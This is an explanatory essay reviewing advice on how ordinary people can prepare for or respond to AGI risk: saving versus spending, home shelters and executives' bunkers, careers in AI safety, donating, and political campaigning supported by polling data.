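*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) is for people who survive the arrival of AGI but find that their work is worth much less. Todd recommends large savings, a network of well-informed contacts who can help them make decisions when events move fast, and citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth AGI creates. Citizenship could matter because a government can share out only the wealth it can tax. A commenter on Levin's essay similarly expects any universal income to be far lower outside the United States. But changing nationality usually takes years and may mean leaving family behind, so for most people it is a consideration only if they are moving anyway.

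### Whether to spend or save

The guides contradict each other most clearly on savings. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who expect transformative AI soon and think they should save nothing for old age, and others who want to save more than usual. Its author takes a middle position. Levin is close to the first group. He thinks people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar today rather than keep it until after 2050. Todd is in the second group. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), he again discussed saving more, and also land, which will stay scarce however much AI produces. Mowshowitz would still save most of what he would have saved otherwise, because money gives people options in almost any strange future.

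They differ first about wages. Over the past two centuries, average wages have risen alongside automation, and most economists expect that to continue. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explores how AGI could break the pattern. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people the rest, but AGI could do the rest as well. If it can do an hour's office work for 50 pence, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a society which no longer needs human labour has less incentive to care about people. "Capital" here means not only money but also things like factories and data centres. An ordinary pension might keep its owner fed, but it buys too little of those to give her any influence.

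People also disagree about how much savings will be worth. A commenter on Levin's essay expects consumer goods to become much cheaper and AI shares to keep rising, so savings would buy more later. Levin agrees that prices will fall, with land and housing as relative exceptions. One argument for spending in the same discussion is that people who already have everything they want gain little from more money, because they run out of time to enjoy it, as billionaires do now. Governments might also limit what capital can buy.

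A simple calculation can show which of these assumptions matters most:

*value of saving £1 = the sum, over all possible futures, of p × R × m*

*p* is the chance of a future, *R* is what the pound grows to by then, and *m* is how much good an extra pound does the saver in that future compared with today. Saving another pound makes sense if the sum is above £1. A common rule of thumb is that someone living on a tenth of their present spending gets ten times as much good from an extra pound. The figures below are invented. The first row describes a person who already saves a sensible amount for an ordinary future, so another pound saved is worth exactly as much as a pound spent.

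| Future | Chance (*p*) | £1 grows to (*R*) | Good done by an extra pound (*m*) | *p* × *R* × *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life goes on much as before | 40% | £2 | 0.5 | £0.40 |
| Everyone dies | 20% | – | 0 | £0.00 |
| Nearly everyone becomes rich | 25% | £2 | 0.02 | £0.01 |
| Wages collapse and little help comes | 15% | £2 | 10 | £3.00 |
| Total | 100% | | | £3.41 |

On these numbers, saving is much better than spending, and almost all of its value comes from the last row. Removing all growth halves the total to £1.71, but saving is still better. Spending becomes the better choice only if the chance that everyone dies rises to about 77%, with the other chances shrinking in proportion. But if the chance of poverty falls from 15% to 2%, and the chance of universal wealth rises by the same amount, the total drops to 82 pence and Levin is right. Saving and spending break even when the chance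 of poverty is about 3%.

The dispute is mainly about whether people who survive but can no longer earn a living will have another source of income. Levin's two futures, very good and very bad, leave little room for the case in the last row, while Todd bases his advice on it. The answer depends on politics as much as on technology, because governments will decide whether to share the wealth and whether to respect private savings. Nobody can be confident that the chance of poverty is below 3%, which favours the savers. But Levin doubts that most of his readers have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, and for people on ordinary incomes he is surely right. He does endorse an emergency fund, and Mowshowitz also wants people to put a little more weight on having fun now, so the two are closer in practice than they sound.

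Where people keep the money also matters. Mowshowitz writes that American savers can empty a retirement account early for a penalty of 10% plus income tax, and that it does not take many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty. With a return of 7%, income tax of 25% and a yearly tax of 20% on gains outside the account, it takes about eleven years. That is slightly too long for someone who expects the world to change within a decade, though an employer's contributions can easily make the account worthwhile anyway. Todd thinks long-term loans at a fixed rate may pay off in an AI boom, but Mowshowitz warns against large debts other than a mortgage. A borrower who has spent the money may still have to repay the loan if no catastrophe comes.

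### Shelters, empty pension pots and bunkers

Some people have gone much further than Norman advises. Ulrik Horn, who has started a company to make home shelters, describes one in *Last Line of Defense*. He designed it mainly to protect against a release of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them. The shelter is a plastic bubble that a family puts up inside a garage or barn to shield it from wind. A fan blows in filtered air and keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so any leak should blow outwards.

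Horn assumes that a single microbe getting in would eventually kill everyone inside. Four people need roughly 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, and he allows for 10 million microbes per cubic metre, about the highest level scientists have recorded in dust storms. The filters must therefore stop a trillion microbes (10¹²) a year. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1%, they can let through only one in 10¹⁴. A good filter passes about one particle in 2,000, so five in a row would be enough in theory. But when the Los Alamos laboratory tested such a series during the Cold War, it passed one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst, which would let between one and a hundred microbes into Horn's shelter each year. He is fairly certain that engineers can meet the target, but nobody has done so yet.

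Horn expects the first model to sell for $39,000 and house up to four people, though in another version of his post he says only that it will cost "a reasonable amount". The price includes filters, water sterilisation and a waste system, but not power, food or the equipment for going outside. He estimates that these would bring the first-year cost for a family of four to about $63,000, excluding furniture and a well. His lower figure of under $10,000 a person covers only materials and is based on six people. Patel and colleagues, including Horn, call for prototypes and tests of such shelters. Horn says that most effort should go into preventing a mirror-bacteria disaster, and that he works on shelters because his skills are better suited to that.

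Giving up on a pension costs nothing at first. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, the president of MIRI, said on a podcast that he still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. Not saving may be consistent with that belief, but it is a poor example for anyone less certain, and he has already lived through one decade in which further savings could have grown.

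The evidence about executives' bunkers is more mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) presents these as supplies for a disaster caused by AI. But his list also includes potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so he was evidently thinking about nuclear dangers too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is building an underground space of about 5,000 square feet on his estate in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that *Wired* found the plans, which include an escape hatch, in planning documents. Nothing in those plans connects the shelter with AI. The same article repeats the investor Reid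 Hoffman's guess that more than half of the Silicon Valley billionaires he knows have prepared some kind of refuge.

According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) quote one of her sources, a researcher who was in the room and said that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". He seems to have made the remark, but there is no sign that anyone built the bunker. A plan by foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX is better documented. Court filings from 2023 show that they discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there, in case a catastrophe killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They never carried out the plan.

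The reports about Anthropic are the weakest. The headline of The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) says that tech workers "buy bunkers", but the article mentions only employees scouting remote properties. *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, says that staff discussed buying land in the company's early days but did not complete a purchase. Both articles retell reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, so neither independently confirms the other.

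Even a finished bunker may not save its owner. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told The Independent that "successful prepping is a team sport", because neighbours who have nothing will come banging on the door. His objection is serious for a billionaire on an island, but it hardly applies to Norman's advice, since the neighbours can also afford tinned food and a £40 mask.

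## The case for giving one's career or money to the problem

People who give their careers or money to the problem hope to make a disaster less likely for everybody, whereas a mask protects one household, and only in a disaster that leaves survivors. Their main adviser is the charity 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical career, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd calls a career the biggest lever people have. He says those who want to do good often worry about buying fair trade or turning off the lights, when even a small improvement in their choice of job would do far more good. He had just rewritten the charity's book, *80,000 Hours* (2026), which puts AI at the top of its list of problems.

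Todd estimates that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the danger of losing control of AI, while between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable. That is at least 50 people advancing AI for each one working on the risk, and perhaps 1,000. Early arrivals in a field usually take the easiest useful work, so a newcomer should achieve more in a small field than in a crowded one. But a small headcount can also mean that nobody knows what to do in the field.

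Todd also thinks time is short. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same month, he said that forecasters with good records had told him there was a 10% chance of AI taking over AI research during 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. If that happens, each leading company could run the equivalent of ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one. Someone who spends the next decade preparing could be ready only after the important decisions have been made.

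### Roles, timelines and the three-month route

Todd identifies four broad kinds of work. Technical researchers and engineers measure what AI systems can do and look for ways to control them. Policy specialists work in or around government, where few people understand both the technology and the institutions. Communicators explain the risks, and organisation builders do the hiring, accounts and management for everyone else. He also sees openings for lawyers, economists, biosecurity engineers and historians. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* divides the field into nine paths, including computer security, AI hardware, work related to China and choosing which projects receive grants.

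One of the book's examples is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to stay in the field. She instead went into evidence-based policy, then AI ethics, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd uses her story to argue that people often become interested in a subject once they are good at it.

Nobody knows how much time such a career has to make a difference, so Todd plans for three cases. In the fast case, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030. In the medium case, limits on computing power delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the slow case, present methods become too expensive to improve and progress stalls, possibly for decades. He thinks the slow case is increasingly unlikely.

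Todd advises young people to lean towards the medium case, because someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose a graduate contributes 1 unit whatever happens if she starts at once, but 10 units in the medium case and nothing in the fast one if she builds up experience first. Experience is the better bet unless she puts the chance of the fast case above 90%. But Todd also expects AI to become less neglected, and if ten times as many people are competing to help by the time she has that experience, her advantage could vanish. He tells established professionals to concentrate on the fast case, because they have less to gain from further preparation.

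Training takes time out of the years in which the work still matters. It is worthwhile if:

*H > t × (1 + g) / g*

Here *H* is the number of years left in which the work matters, *t* the years spent training and *g* the resulting gain in productivity. Todd says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years, and recommends it even to someone with only five years left. This is slightly too optimistic if the training takes up the whole year. Someone with five years left would then work for four years at 120%, which is equivalent to only 4.8 years of work without the training. They would need a little over six years to come out ahead. Three months of training with the same gain breaks even at a year and a half. People whose present job does nothing about AI lose no such work while they train.

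80,000 Hours thinks three months is often enough to change direction. It advises people to start with its reading list and a course, usually from the training organisation BlueDot, then choose one of the broad kinds of work and talk to as many people in the field as they can. Todd suggests asking them what an applicant could do in the next three months to be best placed for a particular job. The next steps are to apply for jobs and fellowships (temporary posts with training) and to do a project to show employers. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of safety organisations how newcomers should prepare. They mentioned BlueDot most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and the research programme MATS (*Survey results*, 2025).

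Todd does not promise a job, and advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or elsewhere, or to find some way to help from their current job. A serious attempt takes three months, but getting hired may take far longer.

### What one more person adds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety organisation hires Anna, who does 110 units of useful work a year. The next candidate, Omar, would have done 100. Anna is 10% better, and her counterfactual impact in the post is 10 units, because Omar would have done the rest. The full sum also includes what each of them would do elsewhere:

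*counterfactual impact = (her work − the next candidate's work) + what the next candidate does instead − what she would have done instead*

If Omar goes back to selling insurance, Anna's decision still adds 10 units of good. If he takes a post at another safety group that would have stayed empty, and does 100 units there, her decision adds 110. More likely, he beats a third candidate who would have done 90 units in that post, and her decision adds 20 plus whatever the third candidate does next. But if Anna was already doing 15 units of good as a nurse, and Omar leaves the field, her move makes the world slightly worse.

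Whether a recruit adds a tenth of a job or a whole one therefore depends on whether the employer has other good candidates or would otherwise leave the post empty. It also depends on whether the preferred candidate really is better, which employers find hard to judge. MATS (2026) compared its fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, and concluded that the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings, although the figure for one intake was 34%. A quarter corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so a candidate who looks much better on paper will on average be only half as far ahead at work. The ratings cover only people who were accepted, and applications may be a better guide across the whole pool, which includes many weak candidates, but Anna still can't know that she is 10% better than Omar.

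### A shortage with long queues

80,000 Hours says the field needs more people, but admissions figures seem to suggest the opposite. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could choose several tracks. The track for experiments on AI systems made offers to 6.4% of those who chose it, the policy and strategy track to 3.8%, and the computing infrastructure track to 2.2%. Pivotal's nine-week research programme in London is smaller, with about 25 people in a cohort.

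Applying for many jobs helps less than one might hope, because the same strong candidates tend to get several offers. If ten applications each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer would be 40%. But the chances are not independent, so other candidates' odds are lower than that.

Jobs in the field also attract many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It mentions one post that received 670 applications, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked immediately qualified. Yet positions stay open for months. A senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and several people had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences.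 Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with a grievance may be over-represented, but the employers' figures also suggest that jobs are hard to get.

The number of vacancies is modest by comparison. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements from 540 organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year. Research skills appear in 43% of them. The AI companies, however, asked for information security skills more often than research skills. About half of the advertisements for leadership posts asked for management experience, and fewer than one in ten asked for research skills. Many jobs, especially senior ones, never appear on the board.

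Employers can have hundreds of applicants and still find nobody to hire. At the end of 2025, MATS asked 23 managers, research leads and funders about hiring needs, and their main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. An organisation that can't train anyone hires only people who already work well alone, and prefers those whom a trusted colleague has worked with. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, wrote that many applicants have great credentials but lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires. He also wrote that organisations can need more people without having the capacity to manage them.

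The critic he was answering thought that 80,000 Hours should say this more plainly, and had a point. The field is short of experienced managers, security engineers and researchers who need no supervision, but not of bright graduates who want to do research. In Anna's terms, most graduates who win a place add only a tenth of a job, because the next applicant would have done nearly as well. A manager whose arrival lets a group take on three juniors adds their work to her own, so someone who has run a hospital department might be more use than another talented programmer, if she can get an employer to consider her application seriously.

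People who do get into the field seem to stay. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* followed up more than 600 former fellows and found, as a preliminary result, that around 80% were still working on AI safety. Many of them might have entered the field without a fellowship, so the figure is of little use for estimating how much difference the fellowships made.

### Working for the companies that build AI

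More than a sixth of the advertisements were for jobs at the AI companies. People who accept the danger disagree sharply over whether anyone should take these jobs.

The best argument for working inside an AI company is access. Safety researchers there can study the newest models before anyone else and use far more computing power. They can also see their ideas through to the finished product, work that MATS's interviewees said cannot be learned outside. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, traces another argument to the research group Redwood Research. If companies are going to build dangerous systems anyway, a few people inside who care about the right things could be decisive at a critical moment. Todd largely accepts this. He says the first few such people can make the easiest safety improvements, even if the company remains far from what it ought to do, and may be able to raise the alarm.

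80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) adds that a responsible company can set an example. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 for deciding when its models were too dangerous to release without further safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year. Employees can sometimes influence a company too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, staff at OpenAI objected to its political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments.

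The argument against working at AI companies is that the great majority of jobs there, including those in sales, marketing and recruitment, help the company succeed and so speed up the race. 80,000 Hours considers this a powerful objection, and advises people to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders completely. It is most worried about work on making models larger, which has driven much of AI progress. Safety work can also speed up the race. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but also made them better products.

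Critics also worry that respected safety researchers lend a company respectability. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Several senior safety staff had left the company that spring, reportedly because it had not given their team the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic this September aligns him with the critics. High pay can make it hard to leave, and people who spend every day with optimistic colleagues may gradually adopt their views for social reasons. Until 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to stop former staff from criticising it.

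Some applicants argue that if they refuse a harmful job, someone else will take it. 80,000 Hours rejects this excuse, using the same reasoning as in Anna's case. An offer suggests that the company expects the applicant to do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. The companies' high salaries also suggest that they are short of talent, in which case a refusal slows them down. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse building dangerous models must also discount the good they would do in a safety job.

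Todd thinks the two sides differ mainly over how likely catastrophe is. Those who expect AI companies to keep going regardless, and think safety research has a fair chance of succeeding, want good people working there. Those who think the research has almost no chance believe that an indefinite pause is the only hope and that every able recruit adds to the race. MIRI, which campaigns to stop that race, is close to the second group. Evidence about careers can't settle this disagreement, but some jobs are easier to justify than others. A job securing models against theft is probably worthwhile at almost any of these companies, while a job promoting their products is worthwhile only if the company as a whole does good.

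Applicants to AI companies should be suspicious of their own reasoning. Todd points out how convenient it is to conclude that the most useful job in the world is also famous and highly paid. He wants anyone who joins to have a concrete plan that would not work elsewhere, and notes that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. Applicants should also know their advisers' possible conflicts of interest. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do about the risks, and discloses that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to the president of Anthropic. Its comparison of the companies dates mostly from 2024, so applicants need newer evidence about how each one behaves.

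### How long the advice will last

Career advice normally assumes that the job will still exist when the training ends. MATS's interviewees already doubted this for junior technical work, and expected demand for it to fall within two to five years. They thought "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, would become more valuable as AI took over the routine work.

But taste may not protect people for long. Clark estimates that AI will probably take over research by the end of 2028, and it would then be choosing the experiments too. A student who plans to earn a living by choosing experiments could graduate too late to do so.

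The change may also come with little warning. Todd says the length of task AI can handle may be growing as much as eightfold a year. If the share of a job that AI can do grew as fast, he argues, it might start at 0.5%, or a few minutes' help a week, and reach 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly everything after three. Newcomers could see nothing wrong with their chosen work until shortly before it disappeared. At the same rate, AI's abilities would grow about 1.7-fold during a three-month career change and eightfold during a year's course. The trend may slow, but it still favours people who can contribute almost at once over people who need a long technical degree first. It also weakens Todd's advice to the young to prepare for the medium case, at least if they mean to prepare by learning to run experiments.

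Other kinds of work may last longer. Policy jobs depend on knowing how institutions behave and on getting along with people who disagree, which MATS's interviewees said nobody can learn from reading alone. Todd also argues that partial automation often increases the demand for people. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The total number of tellers rose for another 20 years before online banking reduced it. Safety research could go the same way for a time, though nobody knows how long. If automation makes experiments easier to run, the people who check them could become more valuable. The MATS interviews support this, since experienced engineers spotted bad AI-written code that juniors accepted.

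### Giving money instead

People who can't or won't change jobs can donate instead. Todd is puzzled that many who consider AI the most urgent problem give their money to the Against Malaria Foundation, and he notes that his colleague Rob Wiblin has donated to a charity for shrimp. He argues that working on one problem while funding another makes sense only if money is far less useful in the first than in the second.

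Todd gives METR, a group that measures how close AI is to automating AI research, as an example of what money can do. In one interview he said it had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. In another he said it had 20 projects and enough staff for two or three. Money would help METR pay for computing power and compete for engineers who could earn enormous salaries at AI companies. Todd does not claim that METR is the best place to give, and a list of unfinished projects doesn't prove that money is the obstacle. MATS's interviewees said that supervision limits growth even where funding exists, and Labenz introduces his interview with Todd by calling funding plentiful for ambitious projects. A donor can ask a group what it would do with the next £10,000. Renting more computing power would be a better answer than hiring someone the group hasn't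 found yet.

Replaceability works differently for money. Suppose a donor gives £1,000 to a group whose main funder would otherwise have supplied it. The funder can then spend that £1,000 on its next-best project. If that project is 90% as good, the donor has achieved nine-tenths of what she intended. Unlike Omar, who might have left the field, the displaced money stays in it. If the funder has more money than good projects, however, her £1,000 just leaves another £1,000 in its account. Small donors therefore do most good where large funders cannot or will not give, or where a group needs to be independent of them. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without three large funders, and it still asks the public for donations.

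Suppose that a year of a researcher's work costs £150,000, including computing, and that a donor earning £35,000 gives away a tenth of her income. Her £3,500 pays for about 2% of that year, so it takes 43 donors like her to fund one researcher. Anna gave up her old job to add a tenth of a post. On these invented figures, five such donors together add slightly more than Anna does, provided the group they fund can find someone to hire. The donors don't need to be hired themselves. A well-paid lawyer who gives £15,000 a year can match Anna's contribution alone. This fits the advice to earn to give, which 80,000 Hours still lists among its top career paths, though Todd thinks most people who can move into the field themselves will do more good that way.

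Donors will also probably never find out what their money achieved. A malaria charity can estimate how many children its nets save, but nobody can say how much the reports from a group that evaluates AI models lower the chance of a catastrophe.

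## The case for political pressure

Most people cannot move into AI safety work, and few can donate enough to fund much of it. In a democracy, they can still vote and put pressure on politicians. In November 2026 Wiblin, who works at 80,000 Hours, published a list of projects for people in this position. He thinks the public as a whole can probably affect the outcome more than the AI companies can.

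Wiblin argues that the US government would have little trouble stopping the race to superintelligence if it made this its top priority. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He thinks the obstacle is that voters do not care enough. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. He expects this to change, because opinion on AI is shifting rapidly and future incidents will probably frighten more people.

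Wiblin thinks politicians fear blame. A letter puts a warning on record, so it can have some influence however much the writer's vote matters. After a bad cyberattack, for example, voters could punish a minister who had ignored their letters. Fear of blame gives politicians less reason to prevent extinction, the disaster that worries campaigners most, because nobody would be left to blame them. But the same law might help prevent both extinction and survivable disasters.

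### Friends, feeds and representatives

Wiblin lists seven projects and tells readers to pick one and start this week. Three of them involve only speaking up, each to a different audience.

One is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about AI. People judge which opinions are reasonable partly by listening to those they trust, so a worried person who keeps quiet leaves others thinking that nobody sensible worries. Wiblin suggests sending material to acquaintances who are starting to be concerned, and explaining how one's own views have changed. He hopes for a cascade, which a little arithmetic can illustrate. If each person who speaks up leads *r* others to do the same, on average, then one person eventually accounts for this many speakers:

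*total = 1 / (1 − r)*, if *r* is below 1

Suppose each person persuaded goes on to persuade *r* others on average. Persuading one person then leads to a total of two if *r* is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade stops only when there is no one left to persuade. Wiblin says a huge shift of this kind is already under way, but nobody knows what *r* is, and friends who agree only out of politeness do not count towards it.

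People can also post repeatedly on social media. Wiblin says that someone is paying for bot farms, networks of automated accounts, to make it seem that most people want a faster AI race and no regulation, though he admits he does not know for sure who. Journalists and officials spend a lot of time on Twitter, so he thinks the bots probably mislead them, and that only large numbers of real people can correct the false impression. This might work, but readers who know that bots are common may discount the real posts too. Politicians' assistants can also look up opinion polls, so posts are more useful as a sign of how strongly people feel, which polls measure less well.

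He also asks people to write to, call and visit their elected representatives. According to Wiblin, representatives take contact very seriously when it is personal and has required some effort from the constituent. That effort is a useful sign, because someone who gives up an afternoon to visit an office may well remember the subject when they vote.

People outside the United States and China can also apply political pressure. Wiblin argues that if a middle-sized country declared AI companies' attempts to automate AI research a national emergency, other governments would find it easier to prioritize the issue.

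### What the polls show

There is good American evidence for the majorities Wiblin describes. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, questioned 2,140 adults in late September 2026 for the poll he links to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it too slow, and a quarter thought the pace about right. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly". That is a weaker view than "dangerously fast", since a person might want AI to slow down because of her job or her electricity bill. The poll also covered only Americans. Wiblin says people want more care even if it shrinks the American lead over China, but AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about competition with other countries than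 about keeping AI under human control.

Other polls point the same way, though their results depend on the question. Half of the voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Over half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a study described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. But hardly anyone is against safety, and the question didn't mention any downside to it. Quinnipiac University did mention a downside and still found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if they slowed development", in the words of EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns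 Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 66% support for more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% support for less. Most voters think that neither President Trump's administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But these majorities would probably shrink if people had to choose a particular law, because "regulation" can mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban.

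Wiblin is also right that AI ranks low. In mid-October AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in November's congressional elections. According to EconoTimes, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the election the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The drop from 35% to 1% is probably mostly due to the question, because AP-NORC's respondents could name several issues, while Cygnal's figure apparently counts only the main one. About a third of Americans care about AI when they vote, but nearly all of them care more about something else.

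For a candidate, the second figure is the important one:

*lead from the issue = N × s × (a − b)*

Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, one candidate promises AI regulation and the other opposes it, and 1% of voters decide their vote on AI. If those voters hold the same opinions as everyone else in Navigator's poll, the share who want more regulation exceeds the share who want less by 54 percentage points, which gives the first candidate a lead of about 1,600 votes (300,000 × 0.01 × 0.54). Converting every opponent of regulation in that group would add only about 700. If 10% of voters decided their vote on AI, the lead would be about 16,000, so Wiblin has good reason to focus on making people care more about the issue rather than on persuading more of them to support regulation.

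The calculation assumes that the candidates disagree about AI, but the AI industry would prefer them to agree. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support in August 2025. Mills notes that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. A voter who cares only about AI can do little in a district where both candidates have taken money from the same network.

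### What campaign groups ask for

MIRI mainly asks people to start conversations. It wants an international "off-switch" (the agreements and physical equipment needed to shut down hazardous AI projects) and sees public awareness as a step towards one. Unlike Wiblin, who begins with friends and family, MIRI favours communication that reaches many people at once, such as a podcast with hundreds of listeners. It tells supporters not to assume somebody else is dealing with the problem, and thinks a large coalition will achieve more than a small, passionate one.

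ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, lobbies lawmakers. Its staff brief them, and it asks supporters to message them and do a few small tasks each week. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes leaving a job as a safety scientist, leading the Canadian work alone, and personally briefing over 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each. He had earlier tried to start what he calls a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view begin to say so once they see others doing it. ControlAI's public statement can help with this, since a nervous politician can see who has already signed.

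PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, puts more weight on local organising. On its action page in 2024, it told people to join or start a local community, attend or organise protests, and lobby their government for a pause. This takes more time than sending a message, but someone who has made friends in a local group is more likely to turn up again.

At the other extreme, Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* takes about a minute. The group normally campaigns on food, water and climate, and its interest shows that the subject has spread beyond AI specialists. Visitors enter their name and address, and the site sends Congress a prewritten letter supporting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. By Wiblin's standard this is a weak message because it takes almost no effort to send. It may lead to stronger ones, though, since the form also invites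 senders to sign up for emails and texts, through which the group can ask them to do more.

*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) sets out a plan to make that many calls to state legislators by May 1, 2027, in support of recommendations that include a cap on AI improving itself. The plan begins with 50 calls by December 1 and requires the total to quadruple in each of the next two months. California has 120 legislators, so each would receive nearly 200 calls, which an office would certainly notice. But the target comes from a model of messaging campaigns and is far less certain than such an exact number suggests.

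Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots campaigning arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety and thinks the chance to slow AI down will not last long. Gates used to run such a campaign and so is understandably sympathetic to them. The groups in the appeal mostly wrote their own descriptions, which nobody has independently checked, so a donor should ask for more evidence.

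### A ban or regulation

These groups agree that AI is moving too fast, but they want different things from governments. Wiblin would like the United States and China to "pace" development and build superintelligence carefully. MIRI wants governments to have the means to shut projects down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go further than any other bill in Congress. According to Food & Water Watch, the Act would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules in place, and would create a cabinet-level agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also prohibit systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Taken literally, this covers AGI as well as superintelligence, and perhaps some models already on sale, since they outperform most people at many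 mental tasks.

A ban is easy to explain, and voters can tell at once whether a politician supports it. Milder rules would attract more allies and could pass sooner, but they also let politicians claim they have dealt with AI. The choice may depend on events. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) wants an ambitious bill ready for the aftermath of a serious AI incident, when Congress might pass something on the scale of the PATRIOT Act of 2001 or the CARES Act of 2020. The PATRIOT Act is a mixed precedent, because Congress passed it six weeks after the September 11 attacks and Americans have argued about its surveillance powers ever since.

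A plan to build superintelligence carefully will not reassure people who oppose building it at all, and distrust makes the disagreement worse. Effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have gone to work for AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to those companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

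### Extinction or electricity bills

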